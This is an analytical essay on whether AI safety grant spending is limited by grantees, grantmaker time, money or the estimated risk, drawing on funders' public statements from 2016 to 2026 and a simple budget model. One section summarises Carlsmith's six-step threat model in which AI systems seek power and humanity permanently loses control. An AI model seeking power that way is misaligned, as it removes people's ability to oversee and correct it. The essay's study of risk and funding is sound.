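# What limits AI safety grantmaking: the supply of good grantees or the estimated risk

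## How AI safety grants are made and what can limit them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The field includes technical research on how AI systems behave and how people can control them, policy work aimed at governments, and training programmes for newcomers. AI companies and governments employ some of the people doing this work. Many others depend on grants, which are sums of money that a donor gives to a person or organisation for a stated purpose and does not expect back.

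A donor's AI safety budget could depend on how likely the donor thinks a catastrophe is, how many good projects there are to fund, or how many of those projects the donor's staff have time to examine. Forecasters and philosophers have worked for years on estimates of the risk from AI, but a better estimate will hardly change the budget if it is set by a shortage of projects or staff.

### The main funders

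The largest share of AI safety grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures works with a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, whose staff look for and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 (Berger and Oehlsen, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and set out to advise many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

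The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from many donors and specialised in small, early grants. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging roughly $42,000 each. It announced its closure in 2026, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that some of these funds are private so that they can support confidential projects. On *Lightcone Commons*, a platform new in 2026, several donors can share evaluators and split the cost of a grant.

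### One grant from start to finish

A donor first sets money aside, some of it in donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a public charity, which legally controls the money while the donor recommends gifts from it. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists two such charities and the Good Ventures Foundation among the bodies that receive its recommendations. Coefficient's staff therefore advise on most grants but do not pay them. The donor can overrule the staff. For example, Good Ventures has stopped funding some of the smaller causes that Coefficient works on, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient.

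Next, a grantmaker, the staff member who handles the grant, looks for a project. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes this and the later stages. Staff find most grantees themselves but occasionally run an open call for applications. Suppose the grantmaker meets two researchers who want to leave an AI company and start an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. After a first conversation, the grantmaker writes a short note for a senior colleague. If the colleague agrees, the grantmaker begins an investigation. This usually lasts one to three months, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant, and takes about 20 hours of the applicants' time. The grantmaker asks what the researchers plan to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what they would do with a larger or smaller sum. The grantmaker then checks the answers with the researchers'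 former colleagues and neutral experts.

The grantmaker then compares the project with other uses of the money. A *funding bar* is the lowest expected good per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. For global health, Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives the value of a year of healthy life as $100,000 and the required return as roughly 2,000 times the cost, so a health programme had to save a healthy year for about $50.

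AI safety has no such number, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented. Open Philanthropy's staff instead sorted their catastrophic-risk grants into five tiers, the fifth being the lowest they would consider. 80,000 Hours describes the judgement behind an AI safety grant as a mixture of rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. It says grantmakers mostly keep calculation for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. A grantmaker can often rank two AI safety projects this way without deciding whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 10%, since both projects address the same danger. The probability matters more to the donor's earlier decision about how to divide money between AI safety and other causes.

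If the case holds up, senior staff approve the grant, often within two weeks. The body that holds the money then runs legal checks, and it has paid more than 99.5% of the grants that reach it. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American charities and 76 days for universities abroad. Once paid, the two researchers can rent an office and hire people. The grantmaker checks on them, commonly every six months, and investigates again when the grant is about to run out.

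Delay at any of these stages can stop a project. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company to found an organisation with Coefficient's funding. Both had other job offers, and she thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had replied more slowly.

Tallinn's grants are recommended by a panel rather than a single investigator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve evaluators entered curves estimating how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do. Tallinn entered similar curves for how much he wanted to rely on each evaluator, and software combined both sets of curves. The recommendations totaled $34.33 million, above the $10 million to $20 million estimated in advance, so the announced estimate was not a ceiling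 for this donor.

### Passive and active grantmaking

*Passive grantmaking* means judging the proposals that arrive, including requests from earlier grantees for more money. Besides accepting or refusing an application, a grantmaker can ask for a bigger budget for one part of the work and a smaller one for another, suggest a hire, or make half the money depend on results. Julian Hazell (2026) describes these options in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years at Coefficient.

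*Active grantmaking* means creating a grant where no proposal exists. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient's AI governance team explains that staff describe a project that would fill an important gap, search for someone who could run it, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The projects on his list include software to detect the theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a better system for recording AI accidents, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

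This work takes more staff time per dollar than passive grantmaking. A grantmaker has to learn an area well enough to know what is missing from it. Good founders usually have good jobs already, so the search for one can take a long time and end without a grant. New organisations also tend to start small. Coefficient's first grant to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some students. Its first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows; it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. Renewing a grant to a large organisation that the funder already knows can move many times as much money as that first grant, for less work. Dollars granted per hour of staff time is therefore a poor measure of what a grantmaker achieves, although it does determine how fast a funder spends its budget.

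Luke Muehlhauser (2026) reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient has shifted effort towards active work and had to close an open call for proposals to free up staff. Grantmakers also have duties that don't directly produce grants, such as advising grantees, writing strategy papers and hiring colleagues. Hazell guesses that these duties took a third of his time.

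### Four possible limits

A grant needs a donor with money to give, someone able to use it, a grantmaker with time to evaluate the grant, and a belief that the danger is serious enough to justify the expense. A lack of any of these can limit spending.

A lack of money limited some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. The fund published disguised descriptions of projects it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for an independent researcher. It told donors that further gifts would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

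The supply of grantees sets a different limit. *Absorptive capacity* is how much money the existing and potential grantees in a field can use well in a given period. In *The Absorption Problem*, the chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, gives examples from outside AI. He points out that childhood vaccination depends on refrigerated transport, clinics and health workers, which money cannot produce quickly. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, spends about $100 million to $150 million a year and faces limits of geography, season and supervision. He also warns that a recipient able to absorb money may do little good with it, as with a museum endowment, which can take any sum forever. Because the definition counts only money used well, a field's absorptive capacity depends partly on the funder's bar for grants and grows when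 the funder lowers it. In AI safety, EA Funds sees a shortage of organisations that can hire people and run projects.

*Grantmaker capacity* is how many grants a funder's staff can find, investigate and approve in a given period. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* reports that when Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in a year, it also roughly tripled its grants, with about the same impact per dollar by its own judgement. This is consistent with staff having been the limit, although a funder that plans to spend more may also hire more. But in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future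 Fund gives the personal view that evaluators' hours are not the main obstacle to spending billions well, and that noticing important ideas others have overlooked matters more.

The last limit is the donor's belief about the risk. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely will give to something else, such as malaria nets, no matter how many AI safety groups apply or how many grantmakers are available.

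A *binding constraint* is the only limit that would raise spending if loosened. Suppose a donor sets aside $12 million for AI safety this year. Ten organisations ask for $1 million each, and eight of them would clear the donor's funding bar. The donor employs two grantmakers, who can each investigate three applications, and the six they choose all clear the bar. The donor therefore spends $6 million. Neither another $5 million from the donor nor a ninth good organisation would raise spending. A third grantmaker would add $2 million, after which the shortage of good organisations would become the binding constraint.

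Real cases are harder to interpret than this, because you can't tell which limit applies just from seeing that a good organisation is short of money. When a commenter asked Muehlhauser why such organisations existed if Coefficient had money to spare, he gave four possible reasons. The organisation might want other donors so that it can stay independent; its extra work might do some good but still fall below Coefficient's bar; it might have found a use for more money only since its last grant; or it might be waiting in the queue for an investigator.

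The limits also affect one another, so one that looks fixed over a year may ease over five. Muehlhauser notes that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time searching for them. Hazell expects donors to give more once there are enough skilled people to find good projects. A donor who becomes more worried about AI can pay for more grantmakers.

### What a risk estimate is

A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, usually by a given date. One of the best known comes from inside Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined one route to disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power for themselves. He split the argument into six claims about the world by 2070:

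1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
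4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control of its future.
6. This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each of the six claims a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities. The result was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in a May 2022 note.

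The product of six probabilities can change a lot when each one changes slightly. For example, six hypothetical probabilities of 60% multiply to just under 5%, and six of 70% to nearly 12%. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would argue about the steps more than the total. The estimate was also his own rather than that of Open Philanthropy, which said in 2024 that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

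Carlsmith also left open what anyone could do to lower the risk, and how such work compared with work on other problems. A donor needs to know both before using a probability to set a budget, because even a large danger doesn't justify spending if money cannot reduce it. A donor who knows both may still be unable to act immediately. In the example with two grantmakers, a risk estimate twice as high might persuade the donor to set aside $24 million and accept all ten applicants, but spending would stay at $6 million until a third grantmaker started work. Carlsmith's estimate has already doubled once, in thirteen months, and it is unclear whether a second doubling would change the budget.

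## What funders have said limited their spending, 2016 to 2026

AI safety grantmakers have sometimes publicly explained why they were not giving more. Nearly all of these explanations come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Grantmakers have seldom cited money as the main limit, but the limits they cite instead have changed over ten years.

### 2016: few projects ready for a grant

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organisation would make AI a major priority for the year. He had hesitated because he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend without spending much time. He believed that some of the few organisations already working on the risks could use substantially more money. But much of what he hoped to support still had to be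 built, including academic centres, fellowships, and institutes that would study how governments and companies should respond to far more powerful AI. He did not know how long it would take for AI to offer as many concrete funding opportunities as Open Philanthropy's other causes.

Karnofsky usually preferred causes with plenty of ready grants and light demands on staff, because he thought Open Philanthropy was "short on capacity relative to funding". AI offered neither, but he chose it because the stakes seemed so much higher than in other causes. The work mostly required senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. He was not sure Open Philanthropy would find any very large grants that year. He aimed to prepare for later ones and promised a formal review in about a year.

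He did rely on the probability of *transformative AI*, his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, with moderate confidence, and at 1% or more, with high confidence. He wrote that AI would still have been a focus area if the chance had seemed negligible, but with a lower priority. A forecast of when powerful AI might arrive is only one part of a risk estimate, and he gave no figure for the likelihood of a catastrophic accident. His rough impression was that this likelihood was not high overall, and he could imagine changing his mind within a year or so.

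Belief about AI in 2016 therefore affected spending slowly, by moving senior staff onto the cause, where they could look for grants in later years. A forecast of 20% instead of 10% would probably not have raised that year's total, because ready projects and free staff would have been just as scarce. A forecast of 0.1% might have led the staff to work on something else.

### 2021 to 2024: too few people to judge proposals

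In 2021, the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors asked Open Philanthropy whether too little money, or difficulty with evaluation and trust, kept more people and projects from getting funding. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there who forecast when transformative AI would arrive, replied in a public question session (Cotra 2021, *AMA*) and did not mention a lack of money. She said grantmakers tried not to judge large numbers of early-career applicants one by one, because each evaluation could take a lot of work and the grants were often small. They preferred investigations that might lead to large grants and left most of the small ones to EA Funds. Cotra warned that she was speculating about her colleagues' work, but by her account Open Philanthropy gave small grants less attention, so a good small project could go without money for reasons unrelated to its quality.

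In the same session, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that research on AI timelines mattered much. He suspected that even if he moved everybody's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2032, people would still choose their work for other reasons. Cotra thought he might be right about many individual careers but not about her employer, where such a change "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She did not say whether Open Phil would also spend more in total.

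Cotra started making grants in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and by 2023 she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She spent her first months on researchers who had lost FTX funding. After that, renewals and referrals from existing advisers took up much of her time. She put off an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the replies.

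Open Philanthropy had also found that new research organisations with young and inexperienced founders often brought complications that a university research grant did not. It had no settled policy on when to back them, and working one out would have taken senior staff time, which was already short. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more in 2023 and knew of many projects it might have funded, but many people in the field believed that money for AI safety was very tight, and it would have looked that way to applicants. That October, Cotra advertised positions on her team in *New roles on my team*, as part of a hiring round for more than 20 jobs across Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks.

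The most direct challenge came in 2024, in a comment on Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough opportunities. A reader called this potentially "wildly conservative". The reader wrote that many of the people who had thought longest about transformative AI expected it within ten years, and that published estimates often attributed more than half of all existential risk to AI. The reader guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year. Twice that would still be less than 2% of the $20 billion or more that Open Philanthropy could presumably spend in total.

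A critic gave Open Philanthropy reasons to think the danger was larger and nearer. Open Philanthropy did not address the probabilities in its reply. It gave "lack of staff capacity" as the main reason for the low rate of spending, at least for the time being, and urged anyone who wanted faster growth to encourage people to apply for jobs. Of the public statements, this exchange comes closest to testing the claim that the risk estimate matters little.

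The reply does not account for two things. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy could in theory grant more money per hour of staff time. Open Philanthropy had also just decided to keep a recently raised funding bar. That bar would by itself hold spending down, and it may depend on how large the funder thinks the risk is.

### 2025: scarce grantmakers, scarce grants and the wrong kind of money

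In 2025, Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team at Open Philanthropy for technical safety grants, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back his area over the previous year or two. He partly blamed the difficulty of hiring technical people. He was replying to a critic who had complained that Open Philanthropy gave surprisingly little support to technical work and seemed to have about one full-time grantmaker for it. Favaloro added that when his colleagues had tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" technical grants turned up.

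The remark in brackets makes the rest harder to interpret. If staff had been the only limit, a search for missed grants should have uncovered many excellent proposals that nobody had had time to read. Favaloro did not describe how his colleagues searched, and they may have overlooked projects outside their own circles. Good researchers may also have been available but not yet turned their ideas into proposals a funder could approve. In that case more grantmakers would help, though mostly by persuading and advising people before they applied.

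Alexander Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that suited its founders' ambition to spend down their fortune. He presented this as part of a major change of direction for Open Philanthropy, which would now work much more with other donors. This spending level covered all of Good Ventures' causes, so it did not set a sum for AI safety. The example does show that a donor's timetable can limit a budget regardless of the supply of grantees or the risk.

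In October came an appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a few weeks before the change of name. It seems at first to contradict everything that grantmakers had been saying about money. Coefficient claimed that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the ones that only just deserved its money. It gave four reasons:

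- Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, may not be a good fit for it.
- The source of a policy group's money affects its influence. A European group gains from having recognisably European donors.
- A few people direct most of the field's money, so other donors can correct their blind spots.
- The field is underfunded for the size of the danger. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change.

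Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also refuse to take more than a minority of their money from one source. If an organisation will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million from other donors, Good Ventures can give it at most $2 million, even if it would like to give $10 million. Each additional dollar from other donors allows Good Ventures to give one more.

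Grants like these lacked a suitable donor, not grantmakers, since Coefficient's staff had already found and judged the projects. The appeal is compatible with what Cotra and Favaloro had said, because money from Good Ventures could be plentiful while money from other donors was scarce. The comparison with climate spending is weaker evidence, because it gives a reason to want a bigger field but does not show that the existing field could have used twenty times the money well.

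Coefficient Giving also acknowledged that it had been slow to act after concluding that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. In 2025 it was trying to catch up. Some of the missing spending was therefore due to a late decision about strategy, and more applicants or a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe might not have made that decision come sooner.

### 2026: grantmakers, then founders

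The 2026 statements are the most emphatic. In March, just after leaving Coefficient, Hazell wrote that it had regularly rejected proposals that plausibly cleared the funding bar, or left them waiting a long time, mostly because staff had no time to evaluate them properly. Promising ideas for new organisations also went unexplored. He could imagine money or ideas becoming the limit one day but thought the field was far from that point.

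In May, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety within several years, but that most of this money was held up because there were so few advisers. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he argued, those millions would usually "just sit in an account for another year". He gave more specific figures for the effect of a vacancy than any earlier writer, but did not show how he had reached them.

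*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, also from Coefficient, says that most of the activities that could improve the outcome had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications to carry them out. If Muehlhauser is right that more search time produces more founders, the shortage of founders is partly a shortage of grantmakers. In September Coefficient opened a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind* (2026).

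The prospect of new money helps explain why nobody at Coefficient named money as the limit by then. Berger expected the wealth of AI companies to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). His forecast covers giving to all causes, and it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

In 2016 Karnofsky worried that a young field offered little to fund. By 2023 Cotra was receiving more proposals than she could read. In 2026 Coefficient wanted to fund organisations that nobody had proposed, so it needed founders, and grantmakers to look for them. People able to run projects were scarce in both 2016 and 2026, but funders came to see the supply of grantees as something their own staff could increase, so they began to describe the shortage as one of staff.

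### Scott Alexander's five organisations

The writer Scott Alexander explained in the comments why he did not find Muehlhauser's account convincing. He had earlier asked Hazell why charities could not just hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell had replied that they needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander wrote that if this was true, people making appeals like Muehlhauser's should say so, because otherwise thousands of people put great effort into applications that have no chance.

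Alexander objected mainly to the money that would "just sit in an account". He named five organisations that he said could each absorb another $10 million in ways that Coefficient itself ought to consider beneficial on balance. They were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study and test AI models for dangerous behaviour, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as an illustration he had not thought through.

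Alexander then brought up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him. They look into applicants for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He reasoned that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, but that if judging grants is too hard for temporary evaluators, the fund may be doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and the five organisations still lacked money.

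Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell about experience. Four members of his team had joined straight from university or around graduate school, and all of them had directed large sums within 18 months. But Coefficient could hire only so many new graduates before it ran short of experienced people to manage them. Hazell added that he had never meant that every grantmaker must be senior, only that senior people were scarcer.

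Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but he gave four general reasons for such gaps: the search for other donors, Coefficient's funding bar, a need that had arisen recently, and the queue. He also thought Alexander might have heard about a need that Coefficient had just agreed to meet.

Only the queue and the recent needs come from a lack of grantmakers. An organisation looking for other donors needs money from somewhere other than Coefficient, and one below the bar would stay below it however many people Coefficient hired. Muehlhauser did not say how common each case was, so his answer explains how the gaps could exist but does not show that a shortage of staff time causes most of them. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to which applicant. That would help the fund and settle much of the argument.

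Alexander's list does not prove that Coefficient was passing up easy grants, either. He claimed that the extra $50 million would do more good than harm, which is a much lower standard than Coefficient's. Another reader observed that almost all five had already received money from Coefficient, most within the past year. If these five were the only such cases, filling every gap would have added only about 5% to the roughly $1 billion that Muehlhauser expected to move from Good Ventures in 2026.

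Muehlhauser replied that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees were groups that Coefficient was happy to support generously. He knew things that made him doubtful about some of the others, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. He also thought the comparison missed the purpose of the new jobs on his team. As far as he knew, the fund responded almost entirely to applications, while his new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and creating new organisations. His reply partly concedes the point, because if quick evaluation of existing groups can move money well, the shortage he described applies mainly to the search for new ones.

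### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Another commenter tried to check the shortage of grantmakers with arithmetic. Extending a published estimate of the field's growth gave about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. Hazell's estimate suggested about 50 full-time grantmakers, which the commenter thought was probably too low. Those figures give 28 workers per grantmaker. At about ten people per organisation, a figure the commenter got from the AI model Claude, each grantmaker would handle roughly three organisations. That seemed a light load, especially since many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and many grants are renewals for well-known groups.

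A grantmaker at Coefficient, speaking personally, answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio measured the wrong thing, because the count left out the people who matter, those who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Bringing them in was one of the team's main priorities, but the work is slow. Some renewals go through very quickly, while in others the grantmaker helps the organisation plan, expand and hire. One member of the team, for example, had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in protecting AI systems from attack.

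The objector was not satisfied, because almost anyone could work on AI safety if somebody paid them, so the proposed count has no obvious upper limit and can justify any number of grantmakers. If there were one grantmaker for every worker, everybody would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. The same might be true when money is plentiful and strong projects are few.

For the existing field, the arithmetic supports the objection. Even at three months each, the upper end of Coefficient's usual range, three consecutive investigations would take only nine months of a year, and grants that last several years need renewal less often. Other commenters noted that small grants to individuals take more time per person, and that space agencies and other public funders use many specialists to judge long applications. Those points add to the estimated workload, but not obviously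 enough to make it unmanageable.

The case for more grantmakers therefore depends on whether they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. One reader of Muehlhauser's article wrote that a funder with plenty of money and few strong applicants should hire more grantmakers only if it has good evidence that active grantmaking works. The reader had not seen such evidence. A supporter listed a few promising examples but agreed that the evidence was unclear.

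### How far to trust the statements

Funders know things that outsiders do not. Hazell saw proposals waiting in a queue that applicants could not see, and Muehlhauser had private information about some of the groups that other funders supported. 80,000 Hours reports that other major funders, which it does not name, also told it that staff capacity limits their giving. An outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, however, thought evaluators' hours were not the main obstacle.

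Several of these texts, however, were meant to recruit people. Cotra's account in 2023 and the reply in 2024 both invited readers to apply, and Hazell and Muehlhauser wrote to persuade people to become grantmakers. The report from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, appeared in a career guide. The appeal for more funders was meant to raise money. In October 2025 Coefficient told donors that the field needed their money, and seven months later Muehlhauser told jobseekers that there was money to grant but not enough staff to grant it. Both claims can be true, but Coefficient and Muehlhauser each described the shortage that their audience could help relieve.

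Statements that did not help to recruit anyone deserve more weight. Karnofsky raised the lack of ready grants as a reason against his own proposal. Favaloro weakened his case for more grantmakers by remarking on how few excellent grants there were. In its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that it might have to pause the form if it lacked the staff to evaluate proposals properly, and it later closed the call. Together, these statements support the view that both staff time and strong, ready projects were scarce.

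Coefficient's staff shortage was also partly its own choice. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had extended the deadline for the 2026 jobs because too few people had applied. A rejected candidate later posted an email in which Coefficient reported more than 1,500 applications for its grantmaker and generalist roles. Commenters asked why an organisation with millions of unspent dollars did not hire the runners-up. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient does not hire below a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. A reader replied that it should then hire more managers. The number of applications is a poor measure of how many candidates were suitable, and a bad grantmaker could waste a great deal of money. But an employer that sets a hiring bar chooses how much delay to accept in exchange for better judgement, and someone who expects a catastrophe soon has reason to accept less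 delay.

None of the funders quoted here said what they would have spent if they had estimated the risk differently. They all already thought the risk justified large sums, so their experience cannot show what a sceptical donor would do, or how far a more worried donor would go to get round a shortage of staff. Karnofsky came closest with his remark about a negligible chance, but he was talking more about priority than about how much to spend.

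A newer statement suggests that a change in a funder's beliefs can make limited staff time less of a constraint on its spending. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published around September, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking still calls staff time "the main thing" that prevents further growth. But they expected technical, security and field-building grants in 2026 to reach about six times their 2024 level. They said Coefficient was hurrying mainly because they and many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and because it wanted the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donations.

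Coefficient had shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needed the active approval of one person besides the investigator, and staff urged strong grantees to ask for more. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, staff approved $10 million for it. They also approved $160 million for one new research organisation. In effect, Coefficient was moving more dollars per hour of staff time, as the reader had suggested in 2024.

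Coefficient Giving said staff time limited its spending in both 2024 and 2026, although it was spending about six times as much in 2026. Knowing about this limit can help a funder decide what to change next in order to give more, but staff time did not determine the size of the budget, because Coefficient found ways around the limit once it was in more of a hurry. Coefficient does not separate the effect of shorter AI timelines from that of the expected donations, and believing that AI will arrive sooner is not the same as believing that catastrophe is more likely.

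## How much a budget should change when the estimated risk changes

A simple economic model can show how an imaginary funder's budget would respond to a new risk estimate and which facts about a real funder would change the answer.

The model rests on a rule that Open Philanthropy tried to follow in its global health work, as Oehlsen explained in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024). A funder gives first to the cause where a dollar does the most good. As the best projects in that cause run out, each further dollar does less. When the next dollar would do no more good there than in another cause, the funder starts giving to the other cause as well. Oehlsen's article did not cover catastrophic risks, but the same reasoning applies to them.

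### Spending up to the bar

Let p be the funder's risk estimate and x the amount the funder spends on AI safety in a year. Suppose that the next dollar does this much good:

p · A · x^(−η)

A stands for everything apart from p that makes the money worth spending, namely how bad the catastrophe would be and how large a share of the risk a given sum removes. The exponent η (eta) measures how fast the good projects run out. Doubling the budget halves the good that the next dollar does if η is 1, and cuts it to a sixteenth if η is 4. The estimated risk p multiplies the rest because removing a tenth of a 10% risk prevents twice as much expected harm as removing a tenth of a 5% risk.

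The funder keeps spending until the next dollar only just meets the funding bar, written λ (lambda). Setting p · A · x^(−η) equal to λ and solving for x gives the desired budget:

x = (pA/λ)^(1/η)

Doubling p therefore multiplies the desired budget by 2^(1/η). If η is 1, a funder who wants to spend $150 million a year when p is 5% would want to spend $300 million when p is 10%. If η is 4, the funder would want to spend only about $178 million, an increase of 19%.

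Open Philanthropy's assumptions about work outside AI safety give a rough idea of which η to expect. According to the post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. At that value, doubling the worth of every project would multiply the desired budget by more than six. For research and advocacy, which depend more on people, Berger and Oehlsen assumed in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* that returns are roughly logarithmic, which means an η of about 1. They based this on a prior belief, not a measurement.

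*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) uses invented figures to illustrate why returns diminish faster for research. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can spend a second $10 million in a new district almost as well as the first, so its cost-effectiveness falls only from 1,100 to 1,000. A charity that looks for new malaria treatments may not find enough specialists to hire, so its cost-effectiveness falls from 2,000 to 500. Open Philanthropy's bar for global health was then between 1,100 and 1,200 on the same scale, so the second $10 million of research would not have qualified even if the bar had been half as high.

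### When the field can absorb only so much

The formula assumes the funder can spend any amount. If grantees can use only K dollars well this year, or the funder's staff can investigate only K dollars' worth of grants, the funder spends its desired budget or K, whichever is smaller.

Suppose η is 1, K is $100 million, and the funder still wants to spend $150 million at a risk of 5%. The desired budget is then $30 million for every percentage point of risk, and it reaches the ceiling when p is 3.33%. Actual spending is $100 million at 5%, 10% and 50%, so a doubling like Carlsmith's would not change it.

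If the funder came to believe that the risk was 2%, the desired budget would fall to $60 million, and the ceiling would no longer limit spending. A shortage of grantees or staff therefore keeps the budget from rising when the estimate rises, but the budget still falls once the estimate drops below 3.33%.

### What a better estimate is worth

A funder can also ask how much it should pay to learn the true risk before it sets the budget. This amount is the *value of information*, which is how much better the funder can expect its decision to be if it knows the risk first.

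Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. A funder who cannot find out which is right acts on the average, 5%, and would like to spend $150 million. A funder who learns the answer would like to spend $60 million if the risk is 2% and $240 million if it is 8%.

A gain of $1 million here means as much good as another $1 million of grants that only just meet the bar. When η is 1, raising spending from a to b costs b − a and does good worth the desired budget multiplied by the natural logarithm of b/a. If the risk is really 2%, the informed funder spends $60 million instead of $150 million, which saves $90 million but gives up projects worth $55.0 million, a net gain of $35.0 million. If the risk is really 8%, the informed funder spends $240 million instead of $150 million, and the extra $90 million funds projects worth $112.8 million, a net gain of $22.8 million.

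| True risk | Desired budget | Gain from knowing, no ceiling | Gain from knowing, $100M ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60M | $35.0M | $9.4M |
| 8% | $240M | $22.8M | $0 |
| Average of the two | | $28.9M | $4.7M |

The ceiling removes about five-sixths of the value of learning the risk. The uninformed funder already spends the $100 million that the ceiling allows, so learning that the risk is 8% changes nothing. Learning that it is 2% still helps, because the funder can move $40 million to better uses.

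With the ceiling, learning which risk estimate is right has value only because the funder might discover that it should spend less. If the two possibilities were 4% and 6%, both would be above 3.33%, so the funder would spend the maximum either way and the information would be worth nothing. Without the ceiling, it would be worth about $3 million.

### Paying for a higher ceiling

So far K has been fixed, but a funder can usually increase it, for example by hiring grantmakers, training researchers or searching for founders. How much capacity such spending buys is a separate empirical question. How much of it is worth doing depends heavily on the risk estimate.

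At an estimated risk of 5%, the last dollar under the $100 million ceiling does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar at the bar, so one more dollar of capacity would bring a surplus of 50 cents after paying for the grant. At 10%, the last dollar does three times as much good as a dollar at the bar, and the surplus is $2. The surplus quadruples when the estimate doubles because the grant's benefit doubles while its cost stays the same.

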